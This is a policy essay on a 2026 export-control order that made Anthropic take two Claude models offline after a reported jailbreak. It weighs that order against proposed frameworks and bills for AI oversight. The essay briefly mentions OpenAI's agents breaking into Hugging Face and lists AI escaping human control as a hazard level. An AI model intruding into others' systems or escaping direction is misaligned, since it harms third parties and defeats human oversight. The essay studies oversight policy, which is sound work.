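Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing under its new testing program. But on June 12, 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department invoked a different law and told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded within hours by shutting off both models for everyone. This is the strongest AI case for the view that security powers can make oversight stricter.

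### The order to Anthropic

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, and only a few organizations could use it. Anthropic built Fable 5, the public version, on Mythos 5 and added guardrails to keep ordinary users from accessing the most dangerous hacking skills.

A US company warned senior officials that researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around an AI model's guardrails. The company was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government's letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, required it to cut off foreigners anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it had to cut off Americans too.

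On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline until June 30, when he withdrew the whole order after 18 days. He cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

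### Export law as an off switch

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods and knowledge that foreign militaries could use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for items that also have civilian uses. Its rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer works on such technology in San Francisco, the engineer's employer may need a license, just as if it had sent the technology to Canada.

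BIS usually publishes a new control as a regulation. When it wants to move faster, it can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately. It has used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two powers the June letter relied on. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. A BIS regulation lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick signed the letter, but the second power belongs to BIS, whose evaluation was the stated basis for lifting the order.

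The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. People who use Fable over the internet do not receive a copy, because the model stays on Anthropic's servers. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests members thought the law did not already cover it. Mayer Brown also knew of no precedent for using a rule about a few countries' spies to restrict all foreigners.

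Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, still found the order's legal basis at least plausible. But an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

No civilian AI regulator in the United States seems to have had a comparable power. CAISI, the testing center in the same department as BIS, could not even make a company hand over a model. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete AI models built on improperly collected data, as in its 2021 settlement with the photo app company Everalbum, but such cases take months or years. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, House members proposed a law to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). They would have had little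 reason to propose it if a regulator already had that authority.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable was dangerous. David Sacks, the White House's former top AI adviser, said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to the export order as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

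Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government had known about before Fable's release. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, Anthropic also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

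The order worked well if Sacks was right, because the company had refused a reasonable request and the government stopped a dangerous product the same day it acted. But if Anthropic was right, hundreds of companies lost a tool they relied on because of flaws that attackers could find with a competitor's model. The way the dispute ended does not show who was right, since the commitments might have fixed a serious problem or let officials drop a minor one without embarrassment. Outsiders could not judge for themselves because the government did not publish the order or its evidence when it acted, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted.

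### Stopping a model, guarding it and testing it

"Stricter" control of AI can mean a stronger power to stop a model, better protection against theft, or better evidence that the model is safe. A government can have any one of these without the others. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the power to stop a model, legal rights to access models, and independent verification of safety claims as separate gaps in Britain's rules.

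The June order was a powerful way to stop a model, but it applied only to foreigners. It cut off Americans as well only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A company that verified its customers' citizenship could have kept selling to Americans, including criminals who could use the jailbreak as easily as a Russian spy could. Export law would be even less useful against a model that gave dangerous medical advice to American patients, because the harm would have nothing to do with their citizenship.

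The order did little to prevent theft, because a license requirement does not stop hackers from stealing a model. It may have reduced the risk from disloyal foreign employees, but Rozenshtein pointed out that such controls could also exclude researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

It also produced no public evidence about safety. Officials may have learned a lot about Fable from the government's review, but a hospital deciding in July whether to use the model again had only Lutnick's statement and Anthropic's assurances.

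The voluntary framework that the White House finished in August gives the government evidence about a model before release, and its security rules help protect the model from theft. However, it does not formally give the government power to stop a release.

### When a voluntary review becomes a license

Conner nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in the title of his October Lawfare article. A voluntary review can work like a license if companies expect trouble for refusing it or for releasing a model against the government's wishes.

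Events in June gave them reason to expect trouble. On the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. It had shown the government what the models could do, and the government had asked it to limit the release. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models. It had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen the government issue an order against Anthropic, which, by Sacks's account, had refused a government request.

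The label has lasted. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

Conner's description seems fair for an American developer of a closed, very capable model. The framework leaves out open models, so it is at most a license for some products. It also carries no penalty, and a developer might refuse a review and suffer nothing. The order against Anthropic came under export law, seven weeks before the framework existed. But a company deciding whether to refuse has to consider everything the government might do, and the Commerce Department can still send another letter.

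### Nothing to measure a refusal against

An AI company whose model is restricted under security powers has far fewer means of challenging the decision than a drug company has when the FDA turns down a new drug. The drug company receives written reasons, can compare them with published rules, and can ask for a hearing.

Companies can normally ask the head of BIS to reconsider the bureau's decisions, but that official's boss signed the June letter. The 2018 export law also exempts these decisions from the statute that companies usually rely on to challenge federal agencies in court. Companies can still sue on the grounds that the government broke the Constitution or exceeded its powers, as Anthropic's customer did, but a lawsuit usually takes months. The order lasted 18 days, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

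Even a sympathetic judge would have had no published standard to apply. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" because no rule stated how capable a model had to be, or how weak its guardrails, before it needed a license. The executive order's threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and the framework was still secret in October, when Democrats in Congress pressed the White House about it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

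The government could fix part of this under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features that concern it, using a category that export rules reserve for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance which models need a license. The select agent program already publishes a list of the pathogens it controls.

### The November framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes turning security practice into a permanent system. It circulated in Washington in November 2026 with no author or organization named, so readers cannot tell whose interests it reflects.

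The plan starts with a scale of hazard levels. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write it together and publish it within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction. Each level would have required safeguards, and the agencies would check the scale against real incidents.

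It draws partly on the Energy Department's system for nuclear facilities, which depends largely on how much radioactive material a building holds and how far the harm from an accident could spread. Engineers can measure radioactive material in curies, but nobody has a similar unit for AI. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do, and a new jailbreak can make a model more dangerous overnight without changing the model. An AI scale would therefore have to rely on tests, and the agencies would need to revise it often.

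*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the leading companies, as bank examiners are placed in large banks. The examiners would have full access to buildings and models. They would check each model's protection against theft and, while it was still in development, whether its safeguards matched the hazard level. Their role would be limited to national security and would exclude content moderation and business decisions. This limit should make political interference harder, but it could also stop an examiner from acting on a flaw unrelated to an enemy, such as one that endangers patients.

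The liability rules cover AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Contractors would have to assess the risks, have their systems independently tested before deployment, and tell the government about known dangers, gaps in testing and serious incidents. A company could face lawsuits and penalties if it knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented what its system could do. Rockwell, by contrast, could neglect the waste at Rocky Flats and expect the government to cover most of the cost.

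The plan would do most to improve evidence and protection against theft. These aims can conflict because any examiner with full access could leak or steal a model, but security agencies have long experience vetting such people. The plan would also require safeguards and have examiners verify them, though it does not specify who could block a release if a company failed to meet the requirements.

### Strict control through civilian law

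Congress is considering several ways to grant that power. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organizations. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, as the November framework would. The evaluators would test models against government standards even before a company used them internally, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

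The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against others. If it had been in force in July, Hugging Face might have been able to claim damages from OpenAI without proving that OpenAI had hidden anything. Under the November framework, a company's liability would depend on concealment, recklessness or misrepresentation, and on the model's use in defense work.

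Another part of the draft goes further than anything the administration has done under its security powers. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require that people keep meaningful control over the models' development. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The main drawback is that, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the other rules would take effect only after 18 months.

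These bills could be strict without secrecy or a security agency. Advocacy groups asked for something similar in a September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, while leaving states free to add their own rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California officials are considering emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI laboratories.

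Others want independent oversight because AI has become a security matter. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for it because advanced AI is now a strategic national asset rather than just commercial software. The administration has also moved a little in this direction. Its Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. These audits could produce better evidence, though an auditor hired and paid by a company is less independent than a federal examiner.

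### Punishment and favoritism

A government that can stop a model without a published standard could use that power to punish a company. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. In June it was already in court over the Pentagon's attempt to cut it off, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the export order by writing that "every passing day proves" he had been right to remove the company. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation were among the order's critics.

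Some evidence suggests that the administration was not singling out Anthropic. The warning reportedly came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the administration restored access to the models in less than three weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But that request came before OpenAI's launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after its models had launched. Anthropic's refusal or the administration's dislike of the company could explain the difference. Because the letter set no standard, nobody can check whether officials would have treated another company the same way.

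Favoritism would be harder to notice than a shutdown, which the affected company can protest publicly. A company that gets a quick, lenient review has no reason to mention it, and its competitors could not prove that officials had been lenient because they cannot see the test results or the threshold.

Defenders of discretion have a good argument for letting officials act quickly, which is that no legislature can list every dangerous ability in advance and a government that must win a lawsuit first may act too late. But the officials' decisions can still be reviewed afterward. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline immediately in an emergency, and the airline can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that must decide within 60 days. Both agencies are civilian, and the airline knows which safety rules it is accused of breaking.

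Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed something similar in an essay published days before the June letter. He wanted the government to be able to block models that posed unacceptable risks, based on a third-party assessment and with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He has an obvious interest in such protections, but so does any company that might come into conflict with a future administration. Rozenshtein, who is outside the industry, similarly argued that if the government is going to decide when models can be available, Congress should set the standards and procedure for those decisions.
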